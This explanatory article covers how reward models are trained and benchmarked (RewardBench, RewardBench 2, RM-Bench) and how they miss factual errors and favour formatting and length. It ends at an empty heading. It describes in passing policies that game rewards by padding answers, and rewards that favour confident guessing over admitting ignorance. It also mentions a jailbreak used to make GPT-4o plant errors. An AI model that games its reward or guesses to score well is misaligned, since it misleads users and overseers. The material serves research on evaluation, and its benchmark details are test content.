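# Reward models as judges of response quality: missed errors of fact, formatting, mathematical answer form and constraints

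## What a reward model measures and how its ranking errors are counted

A reward model is a learned model that takes a prompt and a language model's response and estimates how good the response is. Developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and because a training run produces far more responses than people could read. The practice developed alongside reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn raw language models into chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. In RLHF, people compare responses, a reward model learns from their comparisons, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores.

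A policy trained on a reward model's scores learns the reward model's errors. If the reward model scores a fluent false answer above a plain true one, training makes fluent false answers more common. A mis-ranking occurs when the reward model scores a response above one that is better by the stated standard. The usual way to measure a reward model's quality is to count its mis-rankings.

### Learning a score from comparisons

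The most common design is the scalar reward model, which outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to build one. Developers copy an existing language model, replace the final layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train the result on preference pairs. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses. The response that a labeller marked as better is called "chosen" and the other "rejected".

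The labels contain no scores, only winners, so the training needs a rule that connects scores to wins. That rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. For a prompt x and two responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it sets the probability that a labeller prefers A at

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

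Suppose response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0. The model predicts that labellers will prefer A with probability e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average, over all pairs, of the loss

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,\text{rejected}) - r(x,\,\text{chosen})}\right)$$

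In the example, the loss is log(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31, if the labeller chose A, and log(1 + e), or 1.31, if the labeller chose B. The size of the resulting correction is one minus the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, so it is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore barely change the model.

The second form of the formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. A constant added to both cancels out, so scores of 102.0 and 101.0 would give the same 73% and the same loss. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because the loss never compares responses to different prompts. So a score of zero has no special meaning, a 3.1 on one question need not indicate a better answer than a 2.4 on another, and raw scores from two reward models share no scale. For this reason, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues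 (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, converted scores into ranks within each prompt before comparing how different reward models treated the same responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, depends on the same cancellation. Its formula for the implied reward includes a term that is hard to compute but depends only on the prompt, so the term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from that of another response to the same prompt.

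The 73% is the predicted chance that a labeller would choose A, not the chance that A is correct. The labeller need not be a person. In the Tulu preference mix, a public training set, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged about 270,000 pairs of responses, so a reward model trained on it learns to predict GPT-4o's choices.

### Several qualities in one number

A labeller comparing two responses may consider whether the facts are right, the text is pleasant to read and the response does what the prompt asked, but the label records only which response they preferred. The reward model must combine all these qualities into one score, though it cannot learn from any single pair which of them decided the labeller's choice.

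A reward model can score a wrong answer above a right one because the wrong one is better presented. Suppose a prompt says that 14 of 40 pupils cycle to school and asks what percentage that is. One response gives the correct answer, 35%, in a single line. Another has a heading, numbered steps and a friendly closing sentence, but arrives at 40%. If the reward model in effect adds 1.0 for a correct answer and 1.2 for a thorough, tidy presentation, the wrong response scores 0.2 higher. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that lead into a 55% predicted probability that the wrong response is preferred. A real reward model doesn't add up separate credits like this, but its scores behave as if it weighed these qualities against each other, with weights learned from the training pairs. If the correct response is also the tidier one in most of those pairs, tidiness predicts the label almost as well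 as correctness does and is easier to detect, and the loss doesn't penalise the model for relying on it.

Experiments confirm that a reward model's rankings depend on its training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model on two public collections of preferences. The model trained on the Tulu pairs picked the on-topic response to a question 71.3% of the time. The model trained on a collection from the Chinese company Skywork did so 93.7% of the time, but it did worse on factual errors. Neither collection comes with a statement of how much weight it gives to relevance or truth, so finding out requires testing.

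Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, describe a single score as a lossy summary of a list of attributes, and say that people often disagree about the attributes themselves. In a dataset where several people rated each response from 0 to 4, their ratings differed by at least two points on 42% of the examples for correctness and 43% for helpfulness. The loss averages over these disagreements, so a response that some raters like and others dislike can get the same middling score as one that everybody thinks is middling. *Open Rubric System* (2026) objects that a single score hides which criterion drove a judgement, so a developer who notices a bad ranking has little information about how to fix it.

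Some developers build reward models that rate qualities separately before combining them. ArmoRM, a scalar reward model from 2024, predicts ratings on 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, then combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. This makes the trade-off between attributes visible but doesn't remove it, since training still needs a single number.

### Three kinds of judge

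A generative reward model is a language model that judges by writing text, such as a critique followed by a score or a choice. Because it works from written instructions, its operator can show it one response or several at once, and can add a rubric, which is a list of separate criteria. Malik and colleagues either showed the model all four candidate responses and asked for the best, or asked it to rate each response separately from 1 to 10. With separate ratings, several responses to the same prompt often received the same score. Showing the responses together avoids these ties but makes the judgment depend on their order. *Open Rubric System* therefore runs each comparison twice with the order swapped, and accepts a preference only when both runs agree.

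An answer checker, which many papers call a verifier, only checks whether the final answer in a response matches a stored reference answer. It may be a few lines of code or a separate language model. It works for questions whose answers can be stored in advance, which covers much of mathematics. Automatic tests serve a similar purpose for programming. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary conversation has no such ground truth, which is why learned judges are still used there.

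| Judge | What it receives | What it outputs | A response to the cycling question that ends in "0.35" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Prompt and one response | One number | The form of the answer is one influence on the score among many |
| Generative reward model | Prompt and one or more responses, sometimes a rubric or a reference answer | Written verdict with a score or choice | The verdict may or may not take up the form |
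| Answer checker | Final answer and reference answer, sometimes the prompt | Match or no match | The result depends on whether the checker treats 0.35 and 35% as equal |

The mistakes a judge can make depend on the information it receives. A scalar reward model usually has no reference answer, so it can give a wrong answer a high score because the surrounding text is persuasive. A checker that compares only the final answer with a reference is unaffected by persuasive text, but it can reject a correct answer because of how it is written, and it cannot detect nonsensical working.

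### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use is best-of-N. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them as r₁ to r_N, and the system returns the response with the highest score:

$$j^{*} = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r_j$$

The policy does not change. Only the top-ranked response counts here, so it makes no difference whether its score is 0.01 or 5 points above the next one.

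Data filtering applies the same selection before training. In rejection sampling, developers draw several responses to each prompt, rank them with a reward model and keep the best as examples for the next round of training. Meta did this for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to update the policy's parameters. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and another model estimates the expected score at that point. The advantage is the reward minus this estimate. The update makes the words of the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO limits how far a single update can move these probabilities, and developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts from the model it started as.

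Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use the auxiliary model. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, usually dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, to get that response's advantage. For example, if four responses score 2.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.0, the average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Adding 100 to every score would leave the advantages unchanged, which suits a reward model whose scores are meaningful only relative to one another. However, *Open Rubric System* notes that in a group where every response fails, the least bad one can still receive a positive advantage.

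Both algorithms respond to the size of score differences as well as to their order, although GRPO rescales those differences within each group.

### Counting mis-rankings

Counting ranking errors requires responses whose correct order is already known. The older test uses pairs of one chosen and one rejected response. The reward model scores each response separately, and it ranks the pair correctly if the chosen one scores higher. Accuracy is the share of pairs ranked correctly, and guessing gives 50%.

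A stricter test requires the judge to rate one right response above three wrong ones, and random guessing scores 25%. A judge that rates the right response above only two of the wrong ones scores zero, although it would win two of the three pairwise comparisons. This test is closer to best-of-N selection, where a single overrated response can be selected over the right one. Malik and colleagues give partial credit when a generative judge ties the right response for first place: half a point for a tie with one wrong response, a third for a tie with two, and a quarter for a tie with all three.

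Percentages from the two tests are not on the same scale. For a rough conversion, extend the Bradley-Terry rule to four options and suppose that the three wrong responses all lie equally far below the right one. A judge that wins a fraction q of its pairwise comparisons then picks the right response out of four with probability

$$\frac{q}{q + 3(1 - q)}$$

Pairwise accuracy of 90% becomes 75%, and 95% becomes 86%. At 50% the formula gives 25%, as it should. A judge's score can therefore be ten or more points lower on one benchmark than on another, even though the judge itself is no worse.

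A reward model that scores well below the guessing rate must consistently favour wrong responses. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some reward models on data with the preferences reversed, and scores among their poor models went as low as 6.1% on the one-of-four test. An otherwise good reward model can also consistently favour wrong responses on a particular kind of question. Such systematic errors recur because they depend on some property of the responses, such as their format. An overall accuracy figure mixes them with random errors.

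Flaws in the reference labels also distort the error count. Before 2024, researchers mostly tested reward models on spare preference data from earlier training projects. Lambert and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy on such tests at between 60% and 70%, because the labellers often disagreed with one another. A ranking counted as an error may therefore be a real mistake, or it may match the view of a minority of labellers. The alternative is to choose pairs in which one response is better for a reason that others can check, such as a bug or a false statement in the other response.

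### From RewardBench to RewardBench 2

Lambert and colleagues did this in RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and collaborators released in 2024. Its main sections use the pairwise format and cover ordinary chat, trick questions, safety, and reasoning in mathematics and code. A further section of older preference data counts at half weight. ArmoRM scored highest of the more than 80 models in the original evaluation, with 89.0.

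Scores on RewardBench have since risen. The scalar models listed in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) mostly score between 93 and 95, which leaves little room to tell them apart. An undated database entry, Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench*, classes the benchmark as saturated. Better judging may not explain the whole rise. RewardBench took its prompts from existing public test sets, and some of those prompts ended up in training data. Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from a training set after finding that they overlapped with RewardBench prompts, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less well for other developers' models than for the ones they had trained themselves. They suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

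Ai2 released RewardBench 2 in June 2025 to address these problems. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users of chat systems. Ai2 obtained them, with the users' consent, through WildChat, a project that collects such conversations. It sorted them with classifiers and by hand, checked them for overlap with twenty common benchmarks, and narrowed an initial set of about 3,000 to the final set. The responses come from 20 language models and, in some cases, from people.

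| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | How the team settled the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | Agreement between two language models |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It satisfies an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program tests the constraint |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the correct answer | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a check by hand |
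| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as appropriate | Written rubrics and a check by hand |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question the user asked | Wrong responses answer an altered version of the prompt |
| Ties | 102 | It is any one of several valid answers | The team wrote and checked the examples |

In every domain except Ties, each prompt comes with one right and three wrong responses. The team collected responses from many language models, partly because it had found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on. In the instruction-following domain, however, all four responses to a prompt come from the same model. Otherwise, an excellent response might break the constraint while a poor one meets it, and it would be unclear which should win.

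Ties covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven. A good reward model should give the right answers similar scores, all higher than the score of any wrong answer. The score for this domain therefore combines a test of whether every right answer outscores every wrong one with a test of whether the gap between the two groups exceeds the spread among the right answers. Ties is the only part of the benchmark that measures the size of score differences. Their size matters in reinforcement learning because a large arbitrary preference for "red" would teach the policy to give that answer every time.

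The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The instruction-following domain has about a third as many prompts as the Focus domain, so each of its prompts counts about three times as much.

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, for example, scores 94.3 on RewardBench and 75.3 on RewardBench 2. By the rough conversion above, moving from two options to four would alone lower 94.3 to about 85, so the change in format may account for around half of the drop. The rest presumably comes from harder questions and the loss of any advantage from familiar prompts.

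### The best scores of 2026

Shortly after RewardBench 2 was released, The Letter Two's *Ai2’s RewardBench 2 Is a Tougher Benchmark* (2025) named Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a generative judge, among the leaders in the initial table. In a revised version of the benchmark paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 77.7, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, ranks first with 84.1. That was still the highest score for an openly available scalar model in the comparison tables of *Open Rubric System* (February 2026) and *Skill-RM* (June 2026).

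The highest overall score of 2026 appears to be 90.7, which *Open Rubric System* reports in February. Its judge is Qwen3-235B-A22B, a general-purpose language model that compares responses two at a time against a written rubric. The score is self-reported and depends a good deal on the rubric and the size of the judge. The same model scored 85.4 with the initial rubric, before an automated search improved it. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the system scored 75.1, below the 78.2 of a Skywork scalar model built on the same base. The judge also receives both responses together, whereas a scalar model must score each one alone.

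*Skill-RM*, also a generative system, reached 85.0 in June with a 27-billion-parameter model. Its 0.9-point lead over the best open scalar model is weak evidence that it is better, because three of the six domains have so few prompts that an overall score has a standard error of about one point.

Other figures from 2026 are not comparable with the official average over all six domains. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), from April, reports accuracy of up to 85.8% on 1,753 of the examples. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), from June, leaves out the Ties domain and sets aside 500 of the remaining prompts for developing its method.

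Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* entry, also undated, classes the benchmark as not saturated. How much models can still improve depends on the type of error. The Skywork model with the highest score among scalar reward models, 84.1, picks the right response 98.4% of the time when the wrong ones are off topic, but only 66.3% of the time when they break a precise instruction.

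## Factual errors in fluent answers

A factual mis-ranking occurs when a reward model scores a response that contains a false statement above a response to the same question that contains none. Both responses may be well written and on topic. This error differs from a style error, in which the model gives a true answer a low score because the prose is dull. It also differs from failing to detect that a response is off topic, since an off-topic response can be entirely true. In the Focus domain of RewardBench 2, for example, one user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong responses instead discuss the bomb's environmental effects or its influence on international relations.

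In the benchmark's factuality domain, the wrong responses do address the question. For example, one user asks how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket. One wrong response describes a nonexistent "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes in Test matches. Another correctly explains that each Test side bats twice with no limit on overs, but wrongly adds in brackets that an innings has a 90-minute time limit. In a third, each team plays at least four innings, but a whole match has at most four. Malik and colleagues note that such errors often appear deep in the response.

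### Why a judge misses a false statement

A reward model usually doesn't look facts up, so it can recognise a false statement only if its base model, the language model it was built from, learned the relevant fact during its own training. If the base model never learned how long a Test cricket innings can last, the reward model has no basis for rejecting a response that says an innings is limited to 90 minutes.

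Even a reward model that has learned the correct fact can overrate an answer that gets it wrong. The false clause may be ten words in an answer of several hundred, and the score also reflects everything the answer gets right. Judges' tendency to favour long, formatted text can outweigh the penalty for the error.

The training labels add to the problem. If a labeller misses a factual error and picks the response that contains it, that pair trains the reward model to score the false answer higher.

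The effect also appears in comparisons between whole models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, collected long answers to six sets of questions, split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. The search results supported 55.0% of DeepSeek-V3's claims, but only 44.7% of those made by DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart trained to reason at length. R1 also made fewer supported claims per answer, 27.0 against 30.7. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it chose R1's 55.0% of the time. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, won 68.0% of comparisons with its non-reasoning counterpart, although the supported share of its claims was 13 percentage points lower.

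GPT-4o's task in these comparisons was to judge how well the answers followed the user's instructions, and the reasoning models may have been better at that. But a developer who used its verdicts as a reward would have trained a model to answer more like the less accurate of the two.

### How RewardBench 2 tests for factual errors

Malik and colleagues collected responses from nine language models to the 475 factuality prompts. They requested some responses in the ordinary way and others with an added instruction to make subtle factual errors.

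GPT-4o then sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate ones, and the team combined them into sets of four. As a check, the team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate response in each set. They discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed and checked a sample of the rest by hand.

Reward models caught planted errors more easily than natural ones, which a model had made unprompted. They scored lowest on trial versions of the test in which the wrong responses contained only natural errors. Using only natural errors would have left too few examples, so the final test mixes both kinds, with slightly more planted errors. A policy in training makes natural errors, so the published scores probably overstate how well these reward models would catch its mistakes.

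### Knowledge and the weight it gets

The best factuality score in Malik and colleagues' table of mid-2025 models is 87.2%, from LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter judge. Even LMUnit picked a wrong response on about one prompt in eight. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model scored 84.6%, Claude Opus 4 82.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 67.4%. With 475 prompts, each score has a standard error of between 1.5 and 2 points, so the gap between the top two could easily be chance, but the gap of almost 20 points between LMUnit and Gemini 2.5 Flash is too large to be chance.

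Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3% as a judge of overall quality, even though the team had kept a set of four responses only if the same model identified the right one as the most accurate. The order of the responses, ties between ratings and chance variation may account for some of the errors. The rest suggest that a judge can recognise the most accurate response and still score another one higher.

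Training data affects the score considerably. On the same base, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a reward model trained on the Tulu preferences scored 75.4%, and one trained on Skywork's preferences scored 62.5%. Models trained on the Tulu data also scored 8 to 13 points higher on the four other bases of similar size on which the team compared the two collections. Training on both collections gave 74.3% on the Llama base, close to Tulu alone. The Tulu collection is more than three times as large, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the data's content from that of its size.

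A larger base model helps too. With both collections, moving from the 8-billion to the 70-billion version of Llama raised the factuality score from 74.3% to 81.3%. But reward models of the same size can score very differently. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained a standard reward model on Qwen3-8B with Skywork's older collection of 80,000 pairs, and it scored 40.2% for factuality. Skywork's own second-generation reward model, also built on Qwen3-8B, scores 79.9%. Both presumably started with the same factual knowledge, so the difference must come from how the developers trained them to use it.

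The highest factuality score that Nikulkov reported in April 2026 is 73.7%, from a 32-billion-parameter model. His models are open and were trained on a modest amount of data to test a method, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest judges of 2026 can do.

### Labels made by language models

Language models wrote the labels for the factuality test, so the labels may miss the same errors as the judges being tested. GPT-4o sorted responses that included its own, and it may mark a false statement as accurate after generating that statement itself. The check with Claude removes such a case only if Claude detects the error. Even then, the check doesn't establish that the chosen response is free of errors, because Claude only had to pick the most accurate of four.

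The objection also applies to the comparison of training data. GPT-4o chose the winners in the Tulu preferences and supplied the first round of labels for the factuality test. A reward model trained on the Tulu pairs may score well partly because it has learned to match GPT-4o's judgments. The published results can't distinguish this from a better ability to detect errors.

Some evidence suggests that the labels measure something real. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses on seven other tests, most of which have fixed answers. Of the six domains, factuality best predicted how well a reward model did at this. However, the correlation was weaker on PopQA, the test of short factual questions, so the domain may measure general competence as much as factual knowledge.

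Models judge less reliably on JudgeBench, which has an independent answer key. It consists of pairs of responses written by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one objectively correct response in each pair. In the results that Wang and colleagues list for the knowledge pairs, GPT-4o picked the correct response 51.6% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.3%, when guessing gives 50%. The better of Wang and colleagues' two reward models reached 55.8%. These pairs are hard, and the two commercial judges date from 2024, but the results are consistent with models having trouble recognising the kinds of error they make themselves. This is a reason to treat GPT-4o's labels with some caution.

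### Watching a score as false words arrive

A scalar reward model's score normally doesn't show whether a particular false statement lowered it. Developers train only the number that the model outputs after the last token (a word or part of a word). The model also outputs numbers after earlier tokens, but training doesn't give them a meaning. Nikulkov found that, for most standard models, comparing the outputs halfway through two responses predicted the better response about as well as a coin toss.

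He added two penalties to the training to make these intermediate numbers readable. One pulls the number after each token towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the number after the next token. Each number then approximates the expected final score, given the text so far. On a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy halfway through the responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on full responses stayed at about 93.5%. The change in the number at each token can be read as that token's contribution, and the contributions add up to the final score.

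Nikulkov then put the question "What is the capital of Italy?" to this model with five different responses.

| Response | What the score did |
|---|---|
| "Rome" | Ended highest of the five |
| "It is Rome" | Fell during the opening words, then rose sharply at "Rome" |
| "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" | Fell when the addition began, then partly recovered |
| "Rome, GA" (a city in the US state of Georgia) | Fell with the addition |
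| "Rome, also known as The City of Love" | Fell with the addition |

So a scalar score can fall when a false statement is added to an otherwise correct answer. But the true addition also left the score below that of the bare answer, so a lower score doesn't by itself indicate a falsehood. The fact is also very well known, and five short responses to one question can't show how the model would score an answer with an obscure error on its second page.

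Another of his examples suggests how a reward model might miss such an error. A response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered over the later, correct numbers. If the same happens in long factual answers, accurate sentences after an error partly restore the score.

Making the score readable did not noticeably improve its accuracy about facts. On RewardBench 2's factuality domain, the new training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 72.6% to 73.7% and lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's from 67.6% to 66.5%. Both changes are within the margin of error.

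### Checking claims against evidence

A judge that lacks a fact would do less damage if it could indicate its uncertainty. Wang and colleagues tried this with a reward model that draws 32 scores for each response instead of giving one. If the scores of the two leading responses overlap heavily, the choice between them is uncertain. Dropping the 30% most uncertain choices raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 50.8% to 57.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions that draw on knowledge of many subjects, it raised accuracy only from 60.9% to 62.9%. Many of the judge's errors on MMLU-Pro were apparently confident, so measuring its uncertainty can't reveal them.

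The alternative is to give the judge access to outside evidence. Peng and colleagues (2025), as described by Chen and colleagues, combined an ordinary reward model with separate programs that verify facts, and used the combination for DPO training. Chen and colleagues made claim-by-claim checking part of the reward in reinforcement learning. In their checker, VeriScore, a language model extracts the verifiable claims from a response, the program runs a Google search for each, and a language model decides whether the results support the claim. The original program took about two minutes per response, too slow for a training run that scores thousands. The team cut this to under five seconds by sending the requests in parallel, though the language models doing the checking needed 32 high-end graphics processors.

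The share of claims with support, known as factual precision, is a poor reward by itself. A response with one safe claim has perfect precision, and so does one that recites true facts on another subject. The team therefore used a reward with three terms:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, b$$

Here T is the number of claims in the response and F is the number of those claims that are supported. The first term is precision, slightly modified to avoid division by zero. The second term rewards detail. In the third term, b is 1 if a language model judges the response better than a reference model's response, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ weight detail and relevance. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

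Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with several versions of this reward, then used GPT-4o to compare the trained models' answers with the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate against original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
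| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, large weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate, because the policy had learned to pad its answers with true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The factuality reward had reduced factual errors but encouraged off-topic answers. The relevance term largely corrected this, and the team chose precision plus relevance, without the detail term, as its main version.

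That version raised precision by 23 points and the number of supported claims by 23%. DPO on pairs selected for their difference in precision achieved almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons with the original model's. The main version's answers still contained about eleven unsupported claims on average, and on biographies fewer than half of its claims were supported.

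VeriScore served as both the training reward and the final test, though with different language models inside it. Some of the gain may therefore come from the policy learning what VeriScore accepts. The team did no human checking, which it says would cost an estimated $4 per response. A claim can lack support because it is false or because the search didn't find the right page.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach but prepares a factual checklist for each question before training starts. It adds a score from an ordinary preference reward model to keep the answers readable, and a length penalty, which works in the opposite direction to Chen and colleagues' detail term. The preference model's tendency to favor fluent text still influences the policy, alongside the factual check.

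### Why a reward can favour guessing

Training with a judge can teach a policy to make things up, even if the judge never mistakes a false answer for a true one. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the policy's best guess has probability p of being correct, guessing gets an average reward of p and saying "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing gets more reward on average even if p is only 5%.

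When "I don't know" earns the same zero reward as a wrong answer, GRPO can directly penalize it. For example, a group of four responses to a question might contain one lucky guess, two wrong guesses and one "I don't know". Their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.25. Subtracting the average gives the lucky guess an advantage of +0.75 and each of the other responses −0.25. The update makes the lucky guess more likely and penalizes "I don't know" as much as each wrong guess.

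The precision term in Chen and colleagues' reward has the same property for very short answers. "I don't know" contains no verifiable claims, so it scores 0/1, or 0. A single unsupported claim scores 0/2, also 0, and a single supported claim scores 1/2, so the policy can't lower its score by guessing. The relevance term probably encourages guessing further, because an admission of ignorance will often lose the comparison with a full answer.

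In a longer answer, a guess does carry a risk. If F of T claims have support, adding a claim that has probability p of finding support changes the expected value of the precision term from F/(T+1) to (F+p)/(T+2). This is an increase only if

$$p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

If 9 of 10 claims are supported, another claim is worth adding only if its chance of being supported exceeds 82%. If only 3 of 10 are supported, a chance above 27% is enough. The term therefore does less to discourage guessing on subjects where the policy is less accurate.

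A developer can discourage guessing by penalizing wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −c and "I don't know" earns 0, guessing raises the expected reward only when the probability of being right, p, is above c/(1+c). This threshold is 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3. A high penalty also suppresses answers that are probably correct, since at c = 3 a policy that is 70% sure of its answer will withhold it.

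The penalty's effect also depends on how reliably the judge detects wrong answers. If the judge accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in five, then with c = 3, guessing is worthwhile when the probability of being correct is above about 69%, rather than 75%. If it instead accepts three wrong answers in four, guessing is worthwhile at any probability above zero.

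## Formatting and length mistaken for quality

A prompt may require a format, such as a table or a limit of 100 words, and a response that ignores the requirement has failed part of its task. A response may also add formatting that nobody asked for, such as headings, bold text and extra paragraphs. Readers may like these additions, but they shouldn't lift a wrong answer above a right one, as they do with many reward models.

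Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, define format bias as a systematic difference in score between responses that differ only in surface formatting, not content. Their main example is Markdown, the notation that turns asterisks into bold text and a # into a heading. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures four such properties by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that produce bold text, none of which depends on whether the answer is true.

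The bias starts in the training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the longer response is chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. Ranking magnifies this mild imbalance. When a reward model can't distinguish a correct response from an incorrect one, even a small positive weight on length decides the comparison, so the longer response ranks higher in every such pair instead of about 60% of them.

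### Nine comparisons from one question

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, October 2024) measures how far style can override correctness. It has 1,327 prompts: 529 in mathematics, 441 in safety, 228 in code and 129 in chat.

Each prompt starts with one correct and one incorrect response, usually both from GPT-4o. For mathematics and code, the team sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and used stored answers or unit tests to find one response of each kind. For chat, they used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its correct answers. People then confirmed that the original was right and the altered version wrong.

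GPT-4o tends to write detailed answers in Markdown, so the team used these as the first style. They had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarise that to make a concise version. In chat, the correct answers average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in plain text and 40 in the concise version. Pairing each of the three correct responses with each of the three incorrect ones gives nine comparisons.

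| | Incorrect: concise | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In easy comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, in normal ones both responses have the same style, and in hard ones the incorrect response is more elaborate. The match is imperfect in chat, where the detailed incorrect responses are about 15% longer than the correct ones in the same style.

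A reward model can give a factual error less weight than a few extra words. For a question about Schrödinger's cat, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement", which made the sentence wrong, lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Padding the wrong sentence with seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

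### Weighing style against correctness

A judge that recognised correct content and ignored style would be about as accurate on hard comparisons as on normal ones. A judge that scores below 50%, the guessing rate, on hard comparisons picks the incorrect response more often than the correct one, though the incorrect response's only advantage is its style.

In the simple model behind the cycling example, a response's score rises by c if it is correct and by s if it has the more elaborate style. Apart from random variation, the correct response leads by c + s in easy comparisons, by c in normal ones and by c − s in hard ones. If that variation is equally likely to favour either response, accuracy on hard comparisons falls below 50% exactly when s is larger than c.

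The accuracies also give a rough estimate of both quantities. If a is the accuracy on a group of comparisons, its log-odds, log(a / (1 − a)), play the role of the lead:

$$\log\frac{a_{\text{easy}}}{1-a_{\text{easy}}} \approx c+s, \qquad \log\frac{a_{\text{normal}}}{1-a_{\text{normal}}} \approx c, \qquad \log\frac{a_{\text{hard}}}{1-a_{\text{hard}}} \approx c-s$$

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the best overall score in the original evaluation, got 89.0% of easy, 74.7% of normal and 46.6% of hard comparisons right. The log-odds are 2.09, 1.08 and −0.14, which fit c ≈ 1.0 for correctness and s ≈ 1.1 for style, so style counted for slightly more.

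The model's accuracy varied widely between subjects. It scored 95.7% on safety overall, where a refusal and a harmful answer are easy to tell apart. On hard comparisons it scored only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so reversing its verdicts there would have given the right answer about 70% of the time.

### Scores since October 2024

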